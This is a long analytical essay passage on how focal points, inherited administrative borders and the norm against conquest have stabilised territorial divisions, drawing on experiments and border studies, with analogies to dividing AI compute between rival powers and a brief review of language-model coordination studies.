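An equal split is the obvious alternative to any unequal division. In a 1992 experiment by Mehta and colleagues, two players could earn £10 by pooling four aces. When one held three aces and the other held one, splitting the money in proportion to the aces would have given them £7.50 and £2.50, but about half the players in each position asked for £5. A third of those with one ace asked for only £2.50, whereas just 12% of those with three asked for £7.50 and a further 24% asked for £6. Players with one ace were thus more willing to accept the proportional split than players with three were to demand it. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni and Sugden, 2025) also found that some players declined an advantage that nearness offered them. A government with three quarters of the chips may be less willing to give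 up its advantage.

People will also give up money rather than accept a small share. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Offers often average 40% to 50% of the sum, and people often reject offers below 20%. They may reject low offers because they resent the proposer, not because an even split stands out more. But a settlement could fail in either case, since Fearon's bargaining range doesn't account for a state that would rather lose something than accept an insult.

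What counts as equal depends partly on what people know. In experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues, two players with different prizes divided 100 lottery points, each of which gave its holder a 1% chance of winning their own prize. If the prizes were $20 and $5, for example, 50 points each would give the players the same chance of winning, while 20 points for the player with the $20 prize and 80 for the other would give them the same expected earnings of $4. Players tended towards 50 points each when the one with the smaller prize did not know both values, and towards equal earnings when that player did. An equal split of chips between two AI powers could likewise stop seeming equal if one learned that the other was getting far more out of each chip.

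### Red players and blue players

An unequal division can also emerge without anyone proposing it. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, recruited 640 people, mostly students at the University of Sydney, for 32 sessions. In 24 of these, each player drew a red or blue card from a shuffled pack, then played a series of anonymous opponents whose colour they could see. Sixteen of the 24 sessions began with 32 rounds of Hawk-Dove, in which a player could win two Australian dollars in a round but lost two if both players fought.

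In 15 of those 16 sessions, players of one colour settled into fighting and players of the other into yielding when they met. This took about 16 rounds on average. Blue was the winning colour in nine sessions and red in six. Players with the winning colour earned an average of 37 cents a round, against 21 cents for the others. The screens showed the average earnings of each colour, so the losers knew they were earning less but kept yielding.

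After 32 rounds, the researchers added a third, co-operative option. If both players took it, each earned three dollars, but if one took it and the other fought, the fighter earned four and the co-operator lost one. The disadvantaged players kept using this option, although standard theory predicts that players will abandon it because fighting paid better against anyone who took it. In the last 11 rounds, when two disadvantaged players met, both co-operated 90% of the time. Two advantaged players did so in only 4% of their meetings and fought each other in about half.

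When players of different colours met, they followed the old convention 81% of the time. Even when advantaged players expected a disadvantaged opponent to co-operate, they co-operated in only 39 of 1,093 cases. But the disadvantaged players nearly caught up by co-operating among themselves, earning an average of 70.5 cents a round over the second game, against 77 for the advantaged.

In the other eight colour sessions, players had the co-operative option from the start, and a colour convention formed in only one session during the first 32 rounds. After the researchers withdrew the option, conventions formed in four of the eight. An unequal convention spread easily when players could only fight or yield, but seldom when they also had an equal option that paid both more. A fixed division of compute might likewise be harder to establish if a joint project with equal benefits were already on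 offer.

The disadvantaged players in Sydney co-operated with one another, but they could not use that trust to overturn the convention, because each meeting involved only two people. The two weaker of three powers might overturn an unfair division if they could form a pact and combine their forces.

The colours came from a shuffled pack and had nothing to do with strength or merit, so the result is good evidence against the view that conventions only reflect power. Students are suitable subjects for testing that view, but they are a poor guide to how much inequality a state would tolerate. A student who fails to agree loses a few dollars. He has no army or voters, and he cannot grow stronger between rounds and then demand more. The board game therefore does not show that governments would respect a division of 8 to 3 and fight over one of 10 to 1.

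Some variations come a little closer to the position of governments. Sitzia and Zheng found that groups of two chose the obvious option more often than individuals did, which is mildly encouraging because governments also decide in groups. But in another board game, players claimed the near disc less often when they did not know what the discs were worth to each side, and no government knows what compute will be worth in ten years. Jackson and Xing compared players from India and the United States. The Indians were more likely to follow a label that pointed to an unequal outcome, while the Americans responded more strongly to one that pointed to an equal outcome. Two powers could similarly differ over which division of compute is obvious.

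### Do language models find the same answers?

Negotiators can now ask a language model what division the other side is likely to accept. Ballestero and colleagues gave 16 models the same kind of open-ended questions they gave people. When the goal was to give matching answers, two copies of the same model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies but more often than people. When the goal was to give *different* answers, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Telling a model whether its partner was a person or a copy changed what it wrote about the partner but had little effect on the results.

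A model can be good at matching other models without being good at predicting people. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. On those, the models tended to choose options in the middle, while people used a wider range of cues, including cultural ones. More reasoning did not help, and one model often wrote an elaborate justification before picking the first option listed. When asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models did as well as people or better.

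The evidence is more mixed when the players want different things. Aharon and colleagues also used a version of the board game in which each player lost a fifth of the value of any disc they disputed. An open model from OpenAI played much like a program that assigns every disc to the nearer player, and got into few disputes. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) compares studies of models and people. In one of those studies, GPT-4 and other older models did worse than people at a game where two players want to match but prefer different outcomes. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), models captured 62% of the possible gains from trade and people 59%, although they bargained in quite different ways.

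None of these experiments had models advise two rivals on an unequal division, but the results suggest that it would matter which models the rivals used. Governments that consulted copies of the same model would probably get similar suggestions. If Washington and Beijing each consulted a model built at home, they might get different answers about which line was the obvious one.

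## Why some inherited borders last and others stay disputed

Officials have usually divided an empire or federation into administrative units before it breaks up. The boundaries between these units determined which governor collected a tax or which court heard a case. Under the principle of *uti possidetis*, they become international borders at independence, so the new governments already have a recorded line and don't have to search a map for an obvious one.

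States that agree to keep what each already possesses may still argue about what counts as possession. In nineteenth-century South America, the former Spanish colonies generally went by the boundaries in the Spanish crown's documents, while Brazil, whose settlers had moved far inland, preferred to count the land each side actually held. Powers negotiating a settlement over chips would face the same choice if one of them had smuggled in chips that export rules forbade it to buy.

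The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had several layers of internal borders, and governments had to choose which layer would become international borders. Boonen (2015), in *Borders in Dispute*, describes how they accepted the republics as states in the early 1990s but not the units below them, such as Chechnya within Russia or Kosovo within Serbia. The Soviet constitution gave the republics a right to secede, and recognizing only the republics limited the number of peoples who could demand a state. When Kosovo declared independence in 2008, it kept its old provincial boundary. South Sudan likewise became a state within the borders of Sudan's ten southern states, although the two countries have continued to dispute parts of that line.

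By Boonen's count, only 17 of the 137 states that became independent in the twentieth century did so with redrawn borders, and none did after 1975. Keeping inherited borders is a fairly recent custom. After both world wars, negotiators also drew borders around ethnic or religious groups, or along ground that an army could defend. Boonen traces the custom to the fighting after the partition of India, which left diplomats afraid of breaking up states along ethnic lines.

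### Why weak states kept lines they called unjust

In 1963 the president of Mali, Modibo Keïta, told a summit of African leaders, "We must take Africa as it is," and warned that territorial claims would introduce a kind of black imperialism. Nearly every government at the summit ruled several peoples and shared some of them with its neighbours. If one of these governments claimed a district because the people there were related to its own citizens, a neighbour could use the same argument against it. The next year, in Cairo, African leaders pledged to respect the colonial frontiers.

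Suppose a government could win a district worth 2 by pressing a claim, but doing so would set off a chain of other claims and raise its chance of losing districts worth 10 from 10% to 40%. Its expected loss would rise by 3, which is more than the 2 it would gain, so it would do better not to press the claim, however good it is. Political scientists call this the Pandora's box argument.

A state with few minorities of its own has less reason to fear that one border claim will lead to others. Most of Somalia's citizens were ethnic Somalis, and many more Somalis lived across the borders in Ethiopia and Kenya. Somalia rejected the Cairo decision and in 1977 invaded the Ogaden, a largely Somali region of Ethiopia. Fear of further claims restrains only governments that have something to lose from them, so a similar fear would restrain AI powers only if each had data centres or chip supplies that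 it could not protect from retaliation.

Many African governments also had reason to accept the colonial borders because they were weak. They had little control over the countryside and could not count on winning a war or holding what they won. Because other states recognised the borders, these governments held title to land their own armies could not have secured.

The leaders may have overestimated the danger of a chain reaction. Boonen checked whether separatist movements multiplied in neighbouring states in the ten years after boundary changes since 1930. They did after 69% of changes that followed existing lines and 62% of those that created new ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But the departures from the rule were isolated, and most governments kept to it. If they had all abandoned it at once, the result might have been much worse, and nobody has been able to observe that.

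### Do old lines lead to fewer disputes?

The best-known evidence in favour of old lines comes from Carter and Goemans's *The Making of the Territorial Order* (2011). They collected data on the new international borders that secession, partition and force produced in the twentieth century, and found that earlier administrative frontiers explained the location of those borders better than nationality or defensible terrain did. Borders that followed old frontiers also had fewer territorial disputes later, and those disputes were much less likely to lead to a military confrontation.

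One explanation is that an old frontier gives negotiators a line to agree on, and afterwards helps the people on either side because they already know where it runs and what it means for them.

Boonen tested the same idea on a wider set of cases and came to the opposite conclusion. The data cover 446 boundary changes, including the cases of decolonisation and peaceful transfer that Carter and Goemans left out. The table shows how often a militarised dispute followed within ten years. A militarised dispute is any threat or use of military force between the two states on either side of the changed border.

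| | Change followed existing lines | Change created new lines |
|---|---|---|
| Militarised dispute, all changes | 68% | 59% |
| Militarised dispute, new states only | 71% | 71% |
| Militarised dispute, changes to a state's home territory | 77% | 55% |
| Civil war in an affected state, all changes | 29% | 25% |

Boonen then allowed for earlier conflict, democracy, alliances, relative power and the size of the territory. The odds of a militarised dispute were still nearly twice as high after a change along existing lines, although the margin of error just included no difference.

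Different definitions account for some of the disagreement. Carter and Goemans counted a border as old if at least 85% of it followed an earlier line from any time since 1648. Boonen required the whole border to follow a line in use at the time of the change. Boonen's main measure also includes clashes unrelated to the border, but this can't fully explain the disagreement, because counting only territorial disputes gave a similar result for home territory, with 69% on existing lines and 47% on new ones.

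For a settlement over compute, who holds the territory afterwards matters more than whether the border follows an old line. If a state takes a whole province from its neighbour, Boonen counts the change as following an existing line, because the province's boundary has not moved. But the transfer breaks the holder's rule, under which each side keeps what it has, and the loser knows exactly what it wants back. New states that keep the territory their administrations already governed are a fairer test of *uti possidetis*, and among new states Boonen found almost no difference in dispute rates between inherited and redrawn borders. That comparison is uncertain because the redrawn group had only 17 states, so two more disputes would have raised its rate by 12 percentage points.

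Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Governments may choose an old line because their relations are too poor for them to agree on anything else, in which case the poor relations came before the border. Controlling for earlier armed conflict only partly corrects for this. Together, the two studies make a reasonable case for new states to start from an old administrative line, but they don't guarantee that those states will live peacefully beside it.

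### How a border hardens

A border that begins as a compromise can become one that people on both sides would object to moving. Carter and Goemans (2014) argue in *The temporal dynamics of new international borders* that this depends on whether those people learn to organise their lives around the border. They found that new borders became stable much faster when they followed earlier administrative frontiers.

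The process starts with jurisdiction. Once both governments accept a line, a farmer knows which police to call, which court will hear a dispute over a field and which office will register a sale. Along an old provincial boundary, much of this was settled before independence. A new line can turn ordinary work into a border incident, as happened after France and Spain revised their border and farmers kept using land that was now in the other country.

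Clear jurisdiction makes it safer to invest. A merchant can build a warehouse near a crossing if he expects the crossing to be there in ten years, and a bank can lend against land if it knows which country's law governs the mortgage. *International Trade and Coordination* (Carter and Goemans, 2018) found that new borders that followed earlier boundaries disrupted existing economic networks only slightly, or even restored older networks, while new borders without such a precedent disrupted them fundamentally.

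Institutions then develop on each side of the border. Schools teach a national history, parties compete for the votes of the border districts, and officials make careers in the local administration. Simmons and Goemans (2021), in *Borders, International Relations Built on Borders*, regard borders as a foundation of both group identities and the territorial state. After a generation, moving the line would mean changing the citizenship, laws and schooling of people who may never have known any others. A government that still wants the land finds fewer people there who would welcome it.

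Fearon's bargaining range offers one explanation for why this helps. If trade and investment along the border raised the damage of war in the earlier example from 0.1 to 0.15 for each side, the range for A's share would widen from 0.6–0.8 to 0.55–0.85. The same border could survive a larger change in the balance of power.

The evidence is better for the beginning and end of this process than for the middle. Carter and Goemans measured trade and stability, but the role of schools, mortgages and careers is largely inferred from those measurements. The process also depends on people living near the border and making plans around it. A cap on the number of chips has no nearby residents, so it would need other defenders, perhaps companies that had built their business on it.

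### When an older line comes back

The features that make an old line useful for settling a border can also make it useful for challenging one. In *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes*, Abramson and Carter (2016) mapped Europe's boundaries from the Peace of Westphalia (1648) to the French Revolution (1789), then examined the territorial claims governments made after the Congress of Vienna redrew much of the continent in 1814 and 1815. Governments were more likely to claim places where competing historical borders had run.

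A government might want land inside an old border because it has mines or a mountain pass. Abramson and Carter found support for the idea that governments also want such land because old borders still affect how people coordinate long after losing legal force. A leader who says "back to the border of 1780" is proposing a line that his own public, his opponent and foreign governments can all find on a map.

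According to the online appendix to *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes*, leaders made more claims along former borders that had existed more recently and along those that had lasted longer before they changed. Claims weaken with time, but more slowly when the border lasted longer. A line that held for two centuries and disappeared ten years ago is therefore much more dangerous to a settlement than one that held briefly in the distant past.

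Governments may also wait to press a claim. In *Systemic Instability and the Emergence of Border Disputes*, Abramson and Carter find that most territorial claims in Europe appeared while the region's great powers were in crisis, as in 1848 and 1870. A border may therefore stay undisputed because outside powers have been strong enough to discourage challenges. If a settlement over compute depended on one or two governments to uphold it, a crisis in either would be a likely time for others to reopen it.

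Africa had many rival border lines because colonial governments kept moving their borders. A 1922 plan for dividing German East Africa gave Britain the district of Gisaka, which had historically belonged to the kingdom of Rwanda, so that Britain could build a railway. Rwanda's ruler, the Belgians and the Catholic Church campaigned together to get it back. They asked for the border to follow the Kagera River, which they called the natural frontier, and Britain and Belgium agreed. Their demand was easy to state because they could point to the river and the kingdom's old extent.

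*Uti possidetis* sets borders as they stood on a fixed date, so a government cannot choose whichever earlier map suits it best. A freeze on chips would also need a fixed date, because a power whose share had recently fallen would want to use a date before the fall.

Where a border runs also affects whether it is disputed. Goemans and Schultz (2017), who mapped the disputed and undisputed stretches of Africa's borders, found that governments were less likely to dispute stretches that followed rivers or lakes. Disputes were most likely where a border divided an ethnic group that was politically powerful in one country and weak in the other, since the powerful side had a reason to press the claim and the means to do it. Somalia's claim on the Ogaden fits this pattern.

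### How arbitrary were Africa's borders?

Africa is the usual example of arbitrary borders that have lasted, but most of its borders took their final form years after the Berlin Conference of 1884–85. *Endogenous Colonial Borders* (Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet, 2024) uses treaties and diplomatic histories to trace all 107 borders between pairs of African colonies and states as they stood around 1960. Only 7% had taken their final form by 1887, and the median border did so in 1908. The paper shows that the popular account, in which Europeans at the conference ruled lines across a map they did not understand, is mostly wrong.

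Europeans used those years to learn about local conditions, mostly for selfish reasons. The colonial powers had agreed that whoever signed a recognised treaty with an African ruler gained all of that ruler's territory, so each wanted to know how far the territory reached. In 1890 France conceded to Britain whatever "fairly belongs to the Kingdom of Sokoto", a caliphate in what is now northern Nigeria. Neither side knew where Sokoto ended, so they drew a straight line from the Niger River to Lake Chad. French agents later learned that the towns of Maradi and Zinder, south of the line, had been independent of Sokoto. By 1904 France had used this finding to move the border south, including to a point 15 kilometres south of Maradi.

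Paine and colleagues found that older political frontiers directly affected 66 of the 107 borders, or 62%. In 47 cases, the frontier belonged to a precolonial African state. Rivers, lakes or their watersheds were the main feature of 63% of borders, and straight lines were the main feature of 37%, with a few borders counted in both groups. An earlier study claimed that 80% of African borders follow lines of latitude and longitude, but Paine and colleagues found that such lines are the main feature of 18%.

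They also divided the continent into grid squares and compared squares with and without a border. Borders were more common in squares with a river, a lake or the edge of an old state, and less common in squares wholly inside such a state. The Gambia, whose border sometimes cut through a kingdom, is therefore less typical than its fame suggests.

Africa's borders are weak evidence that any line will last once governments have accepted it, because most of them also followed visible water or frontiers that people already knew. Straight lines are the closest equivalent to a division of compute picked at random, but most of them cross deserts. They are the main feature of 78% of borders that lie largely in desert and only 24% of the rest. Few people live in those places and governments have had less to gain by moving the borders, so the borders' survival there proves little.

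An unfair border can still be stable. In Africa, Europeans looked for old frontiers to claim more land and avoid fighting each other, and they seldom asked the inhabitants what they wanted. A border along a river may leave one country with the port and the other with sand. For compute, the African record and the board-game experiments both suggest dividing data centres by whose territory they are in rather than by a percentage alone.

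### What people inside the borders pay

Peace between African governments has not always meant peace for their people. Jama describes a decades-old debate over whether the Cairo decision was statesmanship or a surrender to borders that colonial powers had designed for extraction. Chemng’orem and Niyitunga (2025) conclude that *uti possidetis* helped stabilize the region at first, but also entrenched colonial legacies that now hinder flexible government and peaceful border changes.

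Some of the harm from inherited borders falls on the peoples they divide. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou (2016) compared ethnic groups split by an international border with groups that were not, and found more political violence in the homelands of the split groups. The comparison is most convincing if chance decided which groups were split, and Paine and colleagues give reason to doubt that. Europeans rarely cut through an established state, because its existing frontier was a convenient place to draw the border. They more often divided peoples without a central government, whose lands had no frontier that outsiders recognised. Those peoples may have differed in other ways that also affected how much violence they later faced.

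A divided people could get a bad border changed if it had a better-known one to propose. When Britain and France took over German Togoland after the First World War, the ruler of the Dagomba, a divided people, asked for his kingdom's historical frontiers, and Britain included the land within them in its new territory. The two powers discussed doing something similar for the Ewe, who live on both sides of the border between Ghana and Togo, but decided against it because the Ewe had no clear political frontier to restore.

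Borders also put peoples with no shared history in the same country. Most of the old African states were too small to serve as colonies, so Europeans merged them into larger units that were cheaper to run. Political scientists call this suffocation, and they call the splitting of a group by a border dismemberment. Paine and colleagues think suffocation has received too little attention. Since independence, governments have struggled to extend their authority over such countries, and the difficulty of fitting older institutions into them has often led to civil war.

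The political scientist Boaz Atzili argues that fixed borders can prolong this weakness. In early modern Europe, a ruler who could not raise taxes and an army risked losing territory to a neighbour who could. A government whose borders are safe whatever it does has less reason to build effective institutions, and no stronger state will absorb it if it fails. Rebels and refugees then cross the border, and the neighbours may be drawn into the fighting. A rule against taking territory can therefore leave some of the causes of war in place. This is hardly a case for bringing conquest back, since European rulers built their institutions through centuries of war.

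Paine and colleagues argue that more careful mapmaking would not have removed these harms. Africans had often migrated and mixed, so any fixed borders would have divided some groups, and keeping the old kingdoms from being absorbed into larger states would have required hundreds of separate states. Much of the harm came from outsiders fixing borders at all, and a fairer line would have shifted that harm to other groups more than it reduced it.

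## Whether respect for borders reduced conquest

Africa's governments have mostly left each other's territory alone since independence, and states elsewhere also take land by force less often than they did before 1945. But conquest, the forcible taking of another state's territory, can mean annexing a whole country or occupying one uninhabited island. Researchers who count different kinds of conquest disagree about what has declined and why.

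### What researchers have counted

In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts the deaths of whole states, which she defines as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. From 1816 to 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. The world had about a third as many states then as it has now, so the same risk per state would remove roughly one a year today. But such deaths have been rare since 1945. The exceptions include North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam in 1975 and the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq, which count because Fazal's definition depends on who controls a state, not on where its borders run.

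Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, counts forcible changes to the borders between independent states from 1816 to 2025. The count includes conquest, annexation, occupation and transfers under threat, even if the state that lost territory survived. The number falls after the Second World War, and the fall is clearer when Schultz divides the count by the number of neighbouring pairs of states, since decolonisation created many new borders open to attack. Before 1945 the changes clustered, notably around the two world wars, so any average for that period depends heavily on a few great wars. The clustering also suggests that one seizure encouraged others.

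A government can also claim land without sending troops to take it. Hensel and Frederick (2017), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims*, count explicit demands by recognised governments for land held by another state from 1816 to 2001, including colonies but excluding purely maritime disputes. The number of ongoing claims rose through the nineteenth century, peaked around the First World War, then fell and levelled off. Because the number of states grew so much, claims per state declined sharply, so governments have come to demand land less often as well as to take less of it.

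Goettlich (2025) argues in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* that European international law already placed meaningful limits on conquest in the nineteenth century, including a principle of territorial inviolability. The existence of a legal rule therefore can't by itself explain why conquest declined after 1945.

### The case for a norm

Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, pointed out that by the end of the twentieth century governments had become much less willing to move borders by force, even though scholars often wrote that trade and international institutions were making borders less important. He described a norm against taking territory by force that emerged between 1919 and 1945. Governments accepted it over the next thirty years and built it into institutions from 1976. Western democracies promoted it because they had come to see conquest as a cause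 of major wars and a violation of self-determination. Zacher's dates fit the record fairly well, but nuclear weapons, American power, trade and democracy also spread during those decades, so the timing alone doesn't show that the norm reduced conquest.

Fazal thinks governments have followed the norm largely out of self-interest. Some do not want more land, and others fear punishment or see territorial disputes as a frequent cause of war. In her earlier book, *State Death*, she gives the United States much of the credit for upholding the norm. She also notes that the United States gave up little by committing to it, because it had completed its own conquests before President Woodrow Wilson began to speak for territorial integrity. Whichever power already had enough chips might likewise be the most willing to support a freeze on them.

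The conduct of victorious armies after 1945 supports Fazal better than the dates do. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978, each installed a friendly government and left the border where it was, apart from some contested islands that Vietnam claimed. The United States annexed no part of Afghanistan or Iraq. These invaders had already gone to war, so a wish to avoid war can't explain why they didn't keep the land. A rule against annexation could explain it, but so could convenience, since a friendly government may give an invader most of what it wants without the trouble of ruling a resentful population.

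### Small seizures did not stop

Earlier studies had concluded that conquest fell sharply after 1945 and almost ended after 1975. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, collected more complete data on attempts and separated those aimed at a whole state from those aimed at part of one. The data showed that attempts on whole states had become rare, but attempts on parts of states had remained far more common than earlier researchers recognised. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), Altman's book *Taking Territory* covers 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024 and also finds that small seizures have persisted.

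States also changed how they try to take territory. Before 1945, they often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, they have more often tried a fait accompli, a quick, limited seizure that leaves the other side to choose between accepting the loss and escalating. They have increasingly picked places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where a seizure is less likely to start a war.

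Seizures of small, thinly populated and undefended places did not decline, which does not fit well with Zacher's explanation. The norm forbids taking an island as much as taking a country, so if governments had held back because they thought it wrong to take land, small seizures should have declined along with large ones. Altman concludes that governments are mainly avoiding aggression that could lead to war, and that conquest declined because war did.

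A norm could still have some effect without stopping small seizures. If other states punish the destruction of a country but overlook the loss of a reef, an attacker who fears punishment will choose the reef. The world also has many more borders than in 1918, so a steady number of small seizures would mean a lower risk for each border.

O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, agrees that a norm about territory is not enough. Declarations of war and peace treaties have become rarer along with conquests, and governments often refuse to recognise the results of wars as legal. A rule about territory gives nobody a reason to stop declaring war, so O'Mahoney looks to the belief that war itself is illegitimate. If he is right, the rule that mattered was one against starting wars. Peace between AI powers might then depend mostly on their reluctance to attack each other,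 with the agreed division of chips adding little.

### Did promises make a difference?

If the norm reduced conquest, governments that promised to follow it should have behaved differently. *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory* (Hensel, Allison and Khanani, 2009) distinguishes treaties that only forbid taking territory by force, such as the Covenant of the League of Nations, from treaties that promise general respect for each member's territory. General promises were associated with less territorial conflict, and bans on force alone with more. The strongest effects came from pressure by other states that had accepted the norm, rather than directly from the treaties.

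Hensel and Frederick then applied the distinction to territorial claims. Counting only promises in treaties with at least five members, they measured the average number per state worldwide and the number shared by the two states in a dispute. The table shows how each measure related to the course of claims. They did not test new claims pair by pair.

| | General promises, world average | General promises, shared by the pair | Bans on force only, world average | Bans on force only, shared by the pair |
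|---|---|---|---|---|
| New claims | Fewer | Not tested | More | Not tested |
| Deadly clashes over a claim | No clear effect | No clear effect | More | No clear effect |
| Claim ends by military action | Less often | Less often | No clear effect | Less often, but uncertain |
| Claim ends by peaceful agreement | Less often | No clear effect | Less often | No clear effect |

In these estimates, an increase of one in the average number of general promises per state worldwide was associated with about 93% fewer new claims. An effect that large is hard to believe. The test controlled only for the number of states, and general promises spread from the mid-1960s onwards, alongside many other changes that could have discouraged claims.

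The result on military endings is more useful because it compares individual disputes. Each extra general promise that two states shared lowered the odds of a military ending by about two-thirds, after Hensel and Frederick allowed for the importance of the land, earlier bloodshed and relative strength. But shared promises did not reduce deadly clashes or help the parties reach agreement. Governments that made these promises seem to have kept quarrelling but to have been less likely to end the quarrel by conquest.

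In *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States*, a chapter of his book *How States Die*, Lemke (2025) studied only the developing world. Alongside recognised states, he included "territorial contenders", such as unrecognised Somaliland or rebels who can keep a government out of part of its own country. These contenders became less likely to die after 1945, but he could not reproduce the earlier finding that recognised states had become safer. A norm protecting recognised states should have produced the opposite pattern.

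Gleditsch, who reviewed the book, notes that Lemke defines state death unconventionally, including cases in which a contender replaces a government. A rebel victory can therefore count as a state death even if no border moves, and the norm against conquest was never meant to prevent rebel victories. Gleditsch still considers the findings closer to the idea of an international society with rules than to realism, which explains events mainly by power. Lemke's result casts doubt on the claim that the norm protected states everywhere, but a narrower definition of state death might give a different answer.

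### Borders that have stayed quiet

Schultz's essay offers better evidence that accepted borders help keep the peace, because it follows individual pairs of neighbouring states. A new territorial dispute becomes less likely the longer two states have been neighbours, the longer they have gone without a dispute, and the longer ago their last one ended. After two decades of peace, new disputes are very rare.

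Schultz estimates that 80% of pairs of neighbouring states in 2025 had never had a territorial dispute or had resolved their most recent one at least twenty years earlier. Another 6% had resolved one more recently. A further 7% had an unresolved claim that had not led to military action for at least twenty years. The remaining 7%, or 24 pairs, had active disputes that had led to military action in those twenty years.

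Part of the explanation is that borders become more secure as people come to depend on knowing whose law applies where. But the risk could fall in the same way even if no border became more secure. Suppose there are 100 quiet borders, of which 50 have a 10% chance of a new dispute each year and 50 have a 0.1% chance, for an average of about 5%. After 20 years, only about six of the riskier borders would still be quiet, along with 49 of the safer ones. The average risk among the quiet borders would have dropped to about 1.2%, although none of them had become safer. Twenty peaceful years are therefore a good reason to expect more peace at a border, but weaker evidence that the passage of time made it secure.

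The Second World War was a harder test of respect for borders. Latin American governments had resolved most of their territorial disputes by the 1930s, and none of them reopened a settled border during the war, even as order collapsed in Europe and Asia. However, most of the fighting was far away.

Schultz also considers how conquest could become more common again. A state that takes land may become strong enough to take more, as happened in Europe between 1490 and 1790. Smaller states may join in for a share, as Hungary and Italy did in the Second World War, and a rival may seize land to limit the conqueror's gains, as the Soviet Union did in the Baltic states in 1940. The danger is greatest when the conqueror has wide ambitions, and Schultz is most worried about Russia. China has dangerous claims on Taiwan, in the South China Sea and along its frontier with India, but it has settled its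 borders with many other neighbours.

Doubts about American protection could also encourage attackers, but one case may be a poor guide to another. Reluctance to support Ukraine is poor evidence that the United States would abandon Guyana, two-thirds of which Venezuela claims. Open violations may also weaken the norm itself. Schultz cites an experiment by Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang in which Chinese respondents prompted to think about the invasion of Ukraine were more likely to see force against Taiwan as morally justified.

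He concludes that existing disputes could well escalate, and that widespread challenges to settled borders would be the most destabilising outcome but also the least likely. Crimea is a reason for caution, because Russia went years without acting on its desire for the peninsula until an opportunity arose.

### Other explanations for the decline

If nuclear weapons ended conquest, it should have declined much more where a nuclear power might join the fighting than between states that no nuclear power would protect. A norm against conquest should have reduced it in both cases. Latin American states settled most of their border disputes before the bomb existed, and most African governments kept their inherited borders without nuclear weapons of their own. Argentina tried to take the Falkland Islands from Britain, which had nuclear weapons, so the weapons do not reliably protect small, distant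 places.

Fear of nuclear war fits Altman's finding that attempts to conquer whole countries became rare while small seizures of territory continued. That fear can also protect an invader. A coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait, but no coalition has fought to expel Russia from Ukraine, and Fazal notes that Russia is far more powerful than Iraq was and has nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons probably explain much of the peace between the great powers, but less of the peace elsewhere.

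Conquest may have declined because industry and services let states grow rich without more territory. If so, states with developed economies should have lost interest in conquest first, and land with oil or minerals should still attract attackers, whereas a norm would protect all land equally. Markowitz and colleagues, whom Schultz cites, found that states with developed economies or little dependence on natural resources make fewer territorial claims. Lemke's failure to find safer states in the developing world is also consistent with this explanation.

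In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) found that the material or ethnic value of land mostly does not explain why disputes have escalated since 1945. They argue that attackers more often take territory to be seen taking it, and that military officers' career ambitions often motivate the attempt. The falling value of land may therefore explain why fewer governments want territory, but it does not reliably predict when governments will still seize it.

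**American leadership.** The United States both promoted and enforced the norm, so its influence is hard to separate from the norm's. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational to the World Order* credits American security commitments with maintaining the ban on annexation. If that is correct, conquest should be rarest where the United States offers protection and should return where it loses interest. If governments had instead accepted the norm for themselves, conquest should stay rare in both places.

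The United States tolerated seizures of land by Israel in 1967 and Turkey in 1974, but later led the war to force Iraq out of Kuwait. Letting partners keep land while making an enemy give it up looks more like enforcement by a great power than obedience to a rule. Africa is evidence that the rule itself mattered. Its governments agreed early on to keep their borders, and the political scientist Jeffrey Herbst argues that they did not need the United States to maintain the arrangement. In a model by Hintson and Schultz, states can show such restraint because each fears claims on its own territory, but only under quite restrictive conditions, and other outcomes are always possible.

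President Trump has made possible a clearer test of whether enforcing the norm against conquest kept borders stable. He recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights and Morocco's seizure of Western Sahara, and after returning to office in 2025 he mused about annexing Canada and Greenland. If settled borders stay peaceful as American support for the norm weakens, enforcement mattered less than it seemed.

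Trade could explain the decline in conquest, since a state can buy what it once had to seize. If so, neighbours that trade heavily should be safer whether or not they have promised to respect each other's borders, and trade should have grown before conquest declined. History gives this only limited support. According to Fazal, African and Asian countries that had commercial agreements with imperial powers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries were more likely to lose their independence than Latin American and Middle Eastern countries that hosted those powers' embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and this slight often came before an invasion.

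Recognition seems to have protected those countries better than commerce did, which supports the view that respect for borders reduced conquest. But imperial trading agreements were very different from modern investment between independent states. Settled borders also encourage trade, so we cannot tell from a peaceful and prosperous frontier whether the settled border or the trade came first.

**Democracy.** Democratic leaders may gain less from conquest, partly because they would have to bring the conquered people into their politics. If so, we would expect democracies to be reluctant to conquer and dictators to keep taking land from each other. Hensel and Frederick found no case in which military action ended a claim between two democracies. The odds of a deadly clash in any year of a dispute were also less than half as high when both sides were democracies.

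No military endings occurred between democracies, so Hensel and Frederick could not include democracy in their statistical test of such endings. Some of the apparent effect of treaty promises may therefore be due to democracy. But democracy cannot explain the cases where dictators respected borders, and many of the African governments that kept to the colonial frontiers were one-party states or military regimes.

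### How much credit accepted lines deserve

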